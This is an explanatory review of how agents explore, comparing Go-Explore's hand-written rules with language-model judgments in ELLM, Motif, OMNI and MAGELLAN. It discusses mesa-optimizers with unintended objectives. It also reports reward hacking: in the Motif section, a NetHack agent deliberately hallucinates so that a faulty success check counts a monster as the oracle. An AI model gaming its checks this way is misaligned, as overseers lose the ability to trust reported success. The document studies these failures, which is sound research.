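# Foundation-model judgments as the exploration engine in agents, and where the search for goals happens

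## What exploration is, and what it means to say where the search happens

Exploration is how an agent decides what to try before there is evidence of what will succeed. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, for example to play a video game, steer a robot or repair software. For decades, agents explored by acting at random or by following rules that programmers wrote for the task. Since 2023, many agents have instead used a large language model to make these decisions. An ordinary program records what has happened so far and repeatedly prompts the model for the next step.

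That arrangement makes it hard to tell what deserves credit for an agent's success. If such an agent gets through a game that older methods could not, the model may have generated good suggestions about what to try. But the success may be due mostly to the surrounding program, which kept a record of where the agent had been, or to a prompt whose writer included much of the solution. The difference matters to anyone who wants to inspect or correct the system, because a programmer can read the surrounding program line by line, but nobody can yet read a trained network that way.

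### Forty rooms and one coin

Exploration has long been studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic dilemma. An agent that sticks to the small part of the world it knows (exploitation) will make poor decisions out of ignorance, while one that keeps investigating unfamiliar parts (exploration) gives up immediate reward. This tension is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

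Suppose an agent starts in the first room of a maze of forty rooms in a row, with a single coin in the last one. It goes through one door per move and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, so it has no signal in room 20 that it is halfway there. This is a sparse reward, which the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) defines as one that arrives only after a long sequence of specific actions.

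Directedness is the degree to which an agent's choices of what to try are better than chance at reaching new or useful states. An agent that picks doors at random will eventually reach the coin, but it will take many more moves than necessary. *Markov Chains 2* (2020), a set of university lecture notes, proves that a random walk from one end of a row to the other takes n² moves on average, where n is the number of steps between the ends. When n is 39, the average is 1,521 moves, compared with 39 for an agent that walks straight there. If the agent takes the onward door 60 percent of the time, the average falls to about 183 moves. If it takes that door only 40 percent of the time, the average rises to about 88 million, so its directedness is negative.

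Real tasks can mislead an agent in this way. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the exploration algorithm of that name, counts a problem as hard exploration if its rewards are sparse or deceptive. A deceptive reward gives misleading feedback about the overall goal. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has to find survivors after a disaster while limiting damage to itself. Early on, moving around brings far more damage than survivors, so the instruction to limit damage teaches the robot to stay put.

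The plain row of rooms is slow to cross but not hard, because a computer can make 1,521 moves almost instantly. It becomes hard if every room has two identical doors, one leading on and the other sending the agent back to room 1. A random agent then needs 39 correct guesses in a row, which takes about 1.1 trillion moves on average. An agent that records which doors it has tried never repeats a mistake and needs at most 819 moves. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states the general result that the time needed for undirected exploration generally grows exponentially with the number of states, while directed exploration, which uses a memory of past interactions, can take time that grows only polynomially.

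The terms directed and undirected come from Sebastian Thrun's work in the early 1990s. The evidence then came from a simulated robot in a room with one obstacle. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller let the robot act at random for 10,000 runs. It crashed in 9,993 of them and learned neither of the two good paths to the goal. A second version steered towards regions where its predictions were least reliable, except when it expected a collision. It crashed about 4,000 times in 15,000 runs and found both paths.

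### The model and the program around it

The large models in newer agents are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Such a model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units influence one another. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early example, has 175 billion such parameters.

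The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages in which developers set a model's weights. In pretraining, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples, and a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. In the simplest kind of agent, the weights then stay fixed while the agent runs. If the model predicts that a key will open a locked door in a maze it has never seen, that prediction comes from the weights.

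On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. The scaffold is the program that supplies the prompts, loop, memory, tools and stopping rules. Many sources call the same thing a "harness", and one word is enough for most purposes. Hugging Face separates the two, using "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and carries out its requests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a similar split between what developers assemble beforehand and what executes it, but observes that the split does not hold in practice because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run.

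In the maze, the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the task, a description of the current room and perhaps a list of doors already tried.
2. The model replies with text that names a door.
3. The scaffold reads the door out of the reply and makes the move in the game.
4. The scaffold stores what happened, checks whether to stop, and otherwise goes back to the first step.

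When the model's weights are fixed, the scaffold has to store everything the agent learns about this particular maze as text or data. One such store is an archive, a collection of states the agent has already reached and can return to. Returning is easy in a simulated game because the scaffold can reload a saved position.

### Optimizers, selection and control

"Optimizer" has a narrower meaning in AI safety research than in ordinary speech. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer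 because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and chose this one.

Training a neural network is itself a search for weights that do well on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. The resulting network, like the bottle cap, may not be an optimizer; their example is an image classifier. But training might also find a network that runs its own search, say by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. That network is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". No programmer wrote down its objective, which can differ from the training objective. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until somebody painted the doors blue. A search loop that a programmer writes around a network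 is also an optimizer in this vocabulary, but not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not find it.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the mesa-optimizer work, distinguishes two kinds of optimization and notes that the definition above covers only one of them. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final output. A control process can take only one course of action. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which must turn sensor readings into steering as it flies and cannot undo a turn. It hits a small target among all the places it could have gone, without visiting those places to compare them.

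Both kinds appear in the maze. An agent that has to walk from room 1 in one pass, with each wrong turn counting against it, faces a control problem. If the scaffold can save and reload the game, the agent can use selection, trying every door from the same spot and keeping the best result. One kind can also contain the other. A chess program faces a control problem in the game it plays, where every move counts, and it uses selection to pick each move from the many it examines. A search also has to choose which candidate to evaluate next, and much of exploration consists of such choices. Demski treats them as control problems because the search cannot recover the computing time each evaluation uses.

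The boundary is not sharp. Demski is ultimately unsure whether the distinction sorts objects or only ways of analysing them. A later forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, treats it as a matter of degree, so a process that considers more candidates is more search-like. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether internal search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

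### Five decision points

These definitions distinguish kinds of search. To locate the search in a particular agent, we can go through its loop and identify what makes each choice. An exploring agent has five decision points: which goal to pursue, which state to return to, which action to take, what to store and when to stop.

A choice comes from the model's weights if the scaffold queries the model and acts on the reply. It comes from the scaffold's code if a rule computes it from what has happened during the run, from a person if someone fixed it in advance in code or in the prompt, and from chance if the program draws it at random.

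In a toy case, an agent explores the plain row of forty rooms. Its author writes "find the coin" into the prompt and caps the run at 10,000 moves. On each turn the code reloads the newest room in the archive, the model picks a door, and the code adds the room behind it to the archive if that room is new.

| Decision point | What happens in the toy agent | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prompt contains "find the coin" | Human |
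| State to return to | The code reloads the newest room in the archive | Scaffold's code |
| Action | The model names a door | Weights |
| What to store | The code adds any room not yet in the archive | Scaffold's code |
| When to stop | The run ends at the coin or after 10,000 moves | Human, with the code keeping count |

Chance decides none of the rows here, though it would decide the second if the code drew a room at random. What decides the last row varies a good deal between real systems. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts when execution may stop among the harness's decisions, whereas in the loop that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the run ends when the model delivers an answer instead of calling another tool. Responsibility for some rows is also shared. If the author adds "prefer doors you have not tried" to the prompt, the model still names the door, but the author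 is partly responsible for the choice.

### The counterfactual test

One can test whether a part of the agent makes useful choices by replacing them with random ones, which shows something that knowing where the choices come from does not. The more this replacement worsens exploration, the more that part was directing it.

Measures of this sort often set zero at chance performance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a policy that acts uniformly at random as 0 and full use of the agent's capabilities as 1. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, which is about biological intelligence, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) divide the resources a random walk uses by the resources the organism uses and take the base-10 logarithm. An agent that walked straight through the forty rooms would score about 1.6 on this measure. Both measures grade a whole agent, but Lu, Hu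 and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, compared separate parts with chance by replacing a language model's choices of state and action with uniform random ones.

For the toy agent the test needs only arithmetic. Assume that the model always picks the onward door and that reloading a room costs no moves. The average number of moves to the coin is then:

| | Model picks the door | Random door |
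|---|---|---|
| Code returns to the newest room | 39 | 77 |
| Random room from the archive | 780 | 1,559 |

Choosing doors at random doubles the number of moves, and choosing returns at random multiplies it by twenty. In this maze, then, one line of code directs the search more than the model does. That result depends as much on the maze as on the agent. If each room has thirty doors, only one of which leads anywhere new, choosing doors at random takes 1,170 moves while choosing returns at random still takes 780, so the model directs the search more than the code does.

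The size of each share also depends on whether the effects are measured as added moves or as ratios. In the two-door maze, random doors add 38 moves to the baseline of 39 and random returns add 741, but the two together add 1,520, far more than the sum. As ratios, the effects combine almost exactly. Random doors roughly double the baseline, random returns multiply it by 20, and both together multiply it by almost 40, to 1,559 moves. The ratios may not combine this closely in a real agent, because a good model might notice that the scaffold has put it in a useless room and adapt its choices.

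"Random" also needs a definition at each decision point. The definition is obvious for doors but less so for storage, where Lu and colleagues had the program keep every state instead of a random subset. It is unclear what a random goal would be, or what list a program should draw one from. *Selection vs Control* raises the same difficulty for control in general. A selection process has an explicit set of candidates, so one can be drawn at random for comparison, but for a controller somebody has to decide what the unoptimized alternative would have been.

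The test cannot measure what a part contributes apart from its choices. In the maze with the trapdoors, a random agent needs about 1.1 trillion moves. If an archive stores each new room, and chance picks both the room to return to and the door to try, the average drops to 1,560 moves, because the agent no longer loses its progress when it falls. Those choices are already random, so randomizing them would not reveal the archive's contribution. To measure it, an experimenter has to remove the archive and run the agent without it. Researchers use the word "ablation" both for removing a part and for randomizing its choices, though the two procedures can give very different results for the same part.

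## 2019 to 2021: Go-Explore with hand-written rules and random actions

Researchers at Uber AI published Go-Explore in 2019. Like the archive agent in the maze with the trapdoors, it returns to stored places and acts at random from there. It uses no language model, and its best-known form explores without a trained network. Any direction in the search therefore comes from the archive, the rules around it or the people who wrote those rules.

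Go-Explore's main test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms, several of them locked until the player finds a key. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) traces the field's interest in hard exploration to this game. DQN, a learning program that had done well on many other Atari games, scored nothing on it.

### Detachment and derailment

The usual remedy was a curiosity bonus (also called intrinsic motivation), an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent's network learns to collect this bonus along with the game's points. In one version the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a place, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth.

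Bonuses did help. According to Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, the best earlier algorithm averaged about 11,000 points, more than twice the average human score. But it finished the first level in only one of ten tries, and no algorithm had scored above zero on a second game, Pitfall.

In *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues blame two faults. The first is detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose a maze has two long wings. The agent explores half of the left wing, using up the bonuses along the way, then wanders into the right wing and stays there for a long time. Its network trains on the right wing and gradually stops producing the moves that lead through the left. The far end of the left wing still offers a bonus, but the corridor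 to it no longer does, so nothing draws the agent back. Letting bonuses grow back over time doesn't help much, because the agent can become detached again.

Derailment is the failure to get back to a place before exploring from it. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, including the trip back. If one action in a hundred is random and a distant room takes 500 exact moves to reach, the agent gets there without a random action in fewer than 1 attempt in 100. Taking fewer random actions makes the trip more reliable, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

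The evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent the same description of the world as Go-Explore. The agent got both fingers around the object at least once in all 20 runs they analysed. In 18 of those runs, it did so at most a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, even though grasping often carried one of the highest bonuses available. The agent earned no reward in 2 billion frames (single images of the simulation), while Go-Explore found ways to reach every shelf within 20 million. The evidence for detachment is weaker. Ecoffet and colleagues argue for it from how bonuses work and illustrate it with a schematic maze.

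Remembering places and returning to them is probably not the only way to fix these faults. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) attribute the waste instead to repeatedly retraining a network to pursue a changing bonus. Some agents have also made progress without an archive of places to return to. Agent57, a curiosity-based program from 2020, passed human scores on all the standard Atari games at about the same time as Go-Explore, though it used 100 billion frames and faced easier test conditions. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent that learns skills lasting many moves, such as crossing a room, and chooses among them as if each were a single action. Its largest gains came on games like Montezuma's Revenge.

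### One round of the search

Go-Explore needs a rule for when two states count as the same place, because two images from a game rarely match pixel for pixel. It groups similar states into cells and keeps one state per cell. The version without game-specific knowledge turns the screen grey, shrinks it to a coarse grid and reduces the number of shades. Images that are identical after these steps share a cell.

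The amount of shrinking matters a lot. If it is too strong, every image lands in one cell and nothing ever counts as new. If it is too weak, every image gets its own cell and the archive fills up with trivial differences. In the 2020 version the code regularly tries out random settings on a sample of recent images and keeps the one with the highest value of

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells that a setting produces, T is the number wanted, and H measures how evenly the images spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. A setting that produces four times as many cells as wanted has its score halved. So the code searches for a definition of "place", but people wrote the formula for scoring definitions.

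The other way to make cells is to use domain knowledge, meaning facts about the game that a person decides are relevant. For Pitfall, these are the room number and the agent's position in the room. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers added the level and the keys the agent is holding. Small hand-written classifiers extract this information from the screen.

Each round begins with the choice of a cell. The program draws one at random, with a probability proportional to its weight

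W = 1 / √(C_seen + 1)

where C_seen is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that passed through the cell. Suppose the archive has only three cells:

| Cell | C_seen | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance hall | 99 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Ladder | 24 | 0.2 | 25% |
| High ledge | 3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

A uniform draw would give each cell a 33.3 percent chance, so the rule nearly doubles the ledge's share. The preference is still mild. If the archive holds the ledge and 1,000 cells as familiar as the hall, the ledge's chance is about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under a uniform draw. Carlson calls this dilution and extends the 2019 version's longer selection formula with a term that favours cells on the edge of any unvisited region the agent has already walked around. With only this change, the agent found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, up from 152. On Montezuma's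 Revenge, where such enclosed regions are rare, the score stayed the same.

With domain knowledge, people can steer the choice much harder. For Montezuma's Revenge the weight becomes

0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

where l is the cell's level, L the highest level reached, and h the number of horizontally neighbouring cells already in the archive. The term k is 1 if the agent has never stood at that spot with more keys, and 0 otherwise. Take two cells on the highest level with both neighbours present. One has a count of 99 and the most keys for its spot, which gives it a weight of 1.1. The other has a count of only 3, but the agent has stood there with more keys, so its weight is 0.5. The hand-written bonus for keys has outweighed novelty. A cell one level back keeps only a tenth of its weight.

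Next, the program returns to the chosen cell. The simplest way is to reload the saved game, which prevents derailment because the agent doesn't have to travel back. From there the agent takes 100 random actions, or fewer if the game ends. It repeats the previous action 95 percent of the time, because otherwise it would mostly move back and forth in the same place. The program adds every new cell to the archive. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the program replaces the old state and route with the new ones.

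A robot in a real kitchen can't reload an earlier state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that travels back. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives the screen and a target cell and outputs actions. The program gives the network the cells along the stored route one after another and rewards it for each one it reaches. The program can also use the network to explore, by setting targets next to the agent or elsewhere in the archive. At the start of each exploration step, it chose between the network and random actions with equal probability, so the two can be compared directly. They were equally good at first. Random actions were sufficient for Go-Explore, but over the whole run the network found about four times as many new cells.

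### Scores and the price in frames

With reloading, exploration produces a list of actions that worked once in a game without any randomness. A second phase, called robustification, trains a network to do the same when the game ignores the agent's action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. The training uses the backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a successful run and lets it practise until it scores at least as well as the original. The algorithm then moves the starting point earlier and repeats the process until the agent starts from the beginning.

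The scores below are averages for the final trained networks in the 2020 paper.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from the shrunken screen | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Domain knowledge, return by trained policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

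The 2019 paper had reported a similar 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, and over 650,000 with it. On Pitfall, Go-Explore scored points only with domain knowledge, reaching almost 60,000.

One Go-Explore exploration run with shrunken screens lasted 2 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at normal speed. Each final network learned from ten such runs and then trained for another 10 billion frames, for a total of 30 billion. Exploration runs with domain knowledge needed half as many frames. The version that travels back to earlier states instead of reloading them used 12 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion on Pitfall. The counts for the reloading versions exclude the frames that travelling back would have taken.

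Pitfall gives the better evidence on where the direction came from. On Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge changed both the cells and the selection weight, so the fortyfold gain has at least two causes. On Pitfall the researchers tried a special weight, found that it made no substantial difference, and kept the plain one. The actions were random either way. The score still rose almost fifteenfold, mostly, it seems, because somebody had told the program that room number and position are what distinguish one place from another. (The training phase was also half as long again, which may explain a little of the gain.)

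Mhammedi and Cohan showed that this knowledge could be replaced. They kept the random actions and the reloading but removed the cells. Their program runs many copies of the game at once and regularly moves copies to the state with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the state that a network trained during the run rates as least familiar. It reached 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall after the training phase, with at most 600 million frames per exploration run. Exploration failed when they removed the familiarity measure, so reloading and random actions were not enough by themselves. The method still relied on some human guidance. On Pitfall, the program treated any loss of points as a death, and the researchers switched off the game's timer during exploration.

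### Where the choices come from

For the version that reloads saved states, the five decision points look like this:

| Decision point | What happens in Go-Explore | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach new cells, and known cells with a higher score or by a shorter route | Human |
| State to return to | The program draws a cell according to its weight | Scaffold's code and chance, with a formula people wrote |
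| Action | The program picks random actions and usually repeats the last one | Chance |
| What to store | The code keeps every new cell and every better route | Scaffold's code, with cells that people defined or the code tuned |
| When to stop | A round ends after 100 actions or when the game ends, and a run ends when its frames are used up | Human, with the code keeping count |

The table contains no trained weights, but the search still does far better than chance because the archive preserves the agent's progress, as in the maze. The programmers needed to know how to recognise that the agent had got somewhere new, but not how to get past a particular skull or ladder. They found this recognition the hardest part to write down in a general form, and Intelligent Go-Explore later used a language model for it.

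After training, the network can play without the archive. It has learned to follow the routes that exploration found and to recover when the game disrupts them. It often scores higher than the original runs did. On Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, the average rose from 24,758 points to 43,791. The network has also learned more than a fixed list of moves. The levels after the third are nearly identical, and with the usual time limit removed, one network trained with domain knowledge often passed 40 million points. But the network has no visit counts and no record of which rooms remain unexplored, and it was trained to score points, not to find new places. In an unfamiliar game, it would have no archive to build on and no rule for choosing where to look next. The version that travels back to cells keeps somewhat more of the ability to explore, since its network can head for any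 cell it is given. However, the researchers measured its final scores by sending it to the highest-scoring cell in the archive, so the choice of destination still came from outside the network's weights.

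## 2023 to 2025: Language models set goals and rewards for a learning agent

Go-Explore's programmers had to define what counted as a new place. In 2023, three research groups gave part of that job to a language model. In their systems, the language model's answers determine which results earn a reward or which tasks the agent practises, while a separate network plays the game and learns by trial and error.

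### Novelty that leads nowhere

The standard counterexample to curiosity bonuses is a television showing static. Every image is new and unpredictable, so an agent can watch forever and keep collecting bonuses without learning anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a similar result for a small artificial world where the agent can either make an informative inspection or keep a random display running. If the run is long enough, every policy that maximizes a common count bonus skips the inspection, even though the agent already knows how random the display is.

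An agent may not need a language model to ignore static. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) trains a network to recognise which states tend to follow one another, and uses it to reward states that are unexpected but not merely random. Formulas have more trouble with novelty that is real but pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is new and the agent can learn to produce it, but people would not consider it progress.

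Their solution is to ask a language model whether a state or task is new in a way that matters (an interestingness judgment). People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained to predict their text should have learned the difference. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that someone starting an unfamiliar video game already assumes that keys open doors and that snakes may be dangerous, and tries those ideas first.

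### ELLM: a reward for doing what the model suggested

Du and colleagues call their method ELLM, for "Exploring with LLMs". They tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They expanded the controls to 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a furnace.

At each step, a program describes the scene in words ("You see water, grass, cow, and diamond") and asks Codex, an OpenAI language model, what to do. Codex replies with a few goals, such as "chop grass" or "attack cow". The agent then acts, and the program describes what it did. A second, smaller language model, E, turns the description and each goal into vectors, and the reward is

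R = cos(E(description), E(goal)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If Codex suggested "attack cow" and the agent attacks a cow, the two texts are identical, so the reward is 1. When there are several goals, only the closest match counts. The program also deletes any goal the agent has already achieved in that episode. Without this, the agent just repeated a few easy goals.

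ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. Three methods that rewarded only novelty stayed below 3, and an agent with hand-coded rewards for every sensible goal reached 9. In Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies a room, ELLM put more objects in the right place than the novelty methods in three of four rooms. It did much better in the two rooms where the language model had recognised 86 and 88 percent of the correct places than in the two where it had recognised 50 and 67 percent.

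Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so the agent could not earn a reward for making one. About a third of the goals that earned the agent a reward made little sense.

People also supplied some of the good suggestions, because the prompt contained two example scenes with suitable answers, which included 6 of the 10 sensible goals that earned the agent rewards. Du and colleagues then tried a prompt with only two example goals and a longer list of instructions. The share of good suggestions fell from 65 to 34 percent, but in this preliminary experiment the agent explored about as well as before, so the original examples were evidently not essential and the many bad suggestions did little harm.

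### Motif: half a million comparisons become a reward

ELLM needs suggestions from the language model throughout training. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) instead collected all the language model's answers before training. It used the game NetHack, in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon and sees short messages about events, such as "The door opens."

An existing agent first played many games, and a program collected the messages. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, then compared 500,000 pairs of them and picked the more promising message in each pair, or neither. A small network learned to give each message m a score r(m) that fits those answers, using the rule

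P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Training one network to reproduce another's judgments in this way is called distillation. Finally, a new agent learned to play with the reward

R = r(m) / N³ if r(m) is at or above the median score, and 0 otherwise

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game.

Suppose the network gives "You find a hidden door." a score of 1.6 and "It's solid stone.", which appears when the player walks into a wall, a score of −0.4. The rule then gives an 88 percent probability that Llama 2 prefers the door message. If the median score is 0, the agent gets no reward for the wall message. (This example leaves out Motif's rescaling of the scores.) The agent gets 1.6 for the door message the first time, 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third. However many hidden doors it finds, its total reward for that message stays below 1.93.

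The division by N³ is an ordinary, human-written novelty rule that penalises repetition much more heavily than the 1/√n of older curiosity bonuses. Motif depends on it, and when Klissarov and colleagues removed it, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 had favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is good advice for a human player, but the agent's controls did not let it use those items.

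With the rule in place, an agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards worked better still. Agents trained with Motif also learned to reach the third and fourth levels of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task's own reward never did, with or without a standard curiosity bonus. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the curiosity bonus gave the better final result.

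In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Motif combined with the task's reward succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts. When Klissarov and colleagues removed Llama 2's judgments by giving every message the value 1, the agent made no meaningful progress. Letting a language model play NetHack directly didn't work either, though they spent little effort on the prompt.

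The agent achieved the 30 percent even though it almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate it, and then avoided attacking the next monster it met. If the agent survived long enough, the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as success.

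### How the model's taste can go wrong

The flaw was in the oracle task's success check, not in Llama 2's preferences, but an agent trained on the task reward alone never learned to exploit it. Motif's reward had taught the agent to survive and fight, and the agent used those skills to exploit the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that each reward is harmless alone but together they produce behaviour nobody wanted. When they changed the success check to exclude hallucinations, Motif's agent still found the real oracle, though less often.

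The agent's behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle, even with the faulty check in place. A prompt that asked for combat more than doubled the number of monsters killed, but the resulting reward also favoured attacking the player's own pet. Under the default prompt, Motif's reward had discouraged such attacks, and its agent killed the pet in 33 percent of games, with large differences between runs, compared with 99 percent for an agent trained on the score.

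The general objection is that a model's judgment of what is interesting is only a proxy for what people want, and training optimizes strongly for proxies. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They expect any model of interestingness to show faults when a system optimizes against it, and they suggest continually correcting the model with human feedback.

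ELLM and Motif are directly vulnerable to this problem because they train the agent to increase a reward defined by the language model's answers. Converting text into rewards adds more errors. When Du and colleagues replaced ELLM's exact descriptions of events with captions from a trained network, an agent that chopped a tree often also got a reward for chopping grass, because the sentences were similar. ELLM still explored relatively well, but an agent could in principle learn to seek out such mistakes.

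### OMNI: two filters on what to practise

In OMNI, the judgment affects only the choice of task. The agent receives a task and earns a reward for completing it, so a poor judgment wastes practice but the agent gains nothing by fooling the judge. The system first filters tasks by learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. Code tests the agent at intervals and keeps two averages of its success rate p, one that follows recent results closely and one that lags behind. It then computes

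LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f gives extra weight to early progress. A rise from 10 to 20 percent success counts as 0.19, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent counts as 0.015. Taking the absolute value makes the agent also return to tasks it is forgetting.

For the second filter, a program gives a language model the list of tasks the agent already does well and has it label each remaining task as interesting or boring. The program then multiplies the chance of picking any task labeled boring by 0.001.

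Zhang and colleagues built a version of Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of possible tasks. Each figure below is the median number of tasks the agent learned over ten runs.

| | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
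|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counts as learned once its success rate reaches 20 percent in the first two environments or 60 percent in the kitchen. On the full set of Crafter tasks, the learning-progress formula accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, and the language model adds another 27 learned tasks.

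It is less clear how much of the judgment about which tasks were interesting came from the language model. The researchers had decided in advance that numerical repeats were boring, and the examples in their Crafter prompt marked repeats of a mastered task as boring, so the model may have done little more than apply the rule those examples showed. But OMNI also beat learning progress alone when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of interesting ones, which suggests the model's judgment was somewhat broader.

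GPT-4 invented the kitchen tasks and wrote the conditions for checking them, using a prompt that contained no examples. The comparison agents practised randomly generated tasks with up to ten stages, and most of these tasks were too hard. Zhang and colleagues also tested each agent only on tasks that had come up for its own method. The result of 13 against 2 therefore shows that GPT-4 could propose tasks the agent could learn, but it is weaker evidence that the tasks were interesting.

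### From taste to predictions about learning

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) moved Motif's labelling into the training run and had a language model rate individual messages as helpful or unhelpful. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended OMNI by having a model write whole training environments as code.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applied that idea to Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. A language model writes new levels that build on earlier ones. Code picks which earlier level to build on, with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it favors levels that the agent solves about half the time. The agent's average return was 17 percent higher than with the best competing method, and it won some late fights that agents trained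 with earlier methods never won.

Without a bonus for reaching each level's goal, however, the agent ignored the goal and collected the game's easy rewards for food and materials. Its success rates were then useless as feedback, because a low rate could mean either that a level was too hard or that the agent hadn't tried. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus at least twice as large as the reward the agent typically collected in the ordinary game.

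MAGELLAN replaced fixed taste with a prediction that the system learns. OMNI has to test the agent on every task to measure its progress, which becomes too expensive with tens of thousands of tasks. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model to predict C(g), the agent's chance of achieving goal g, from the agent's own successes and failures. The estimate of progress is

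|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where the second term comes from a saved older copy of the predictor. If the current predictor puts the agent's chance of growing a plant at 60 percent and the older copy puts it at 20 percent, the estimated progress is 0.4. One result also changes the predictions for similar goals, so the agent doesn't have to try them all.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game with 25,000 goals. Eighty percent of the goals are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants it depends on. Among the methods that did not use human-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90 percent success in every category. A method that used such groups learned faster because people had put all the impossible goals into one group, which it could easily skip. MAGELLAN did poorly when the researchers froze the language model's weights and trained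 only a small network on top, so pretraining alone was not enough for it to judge goals well.

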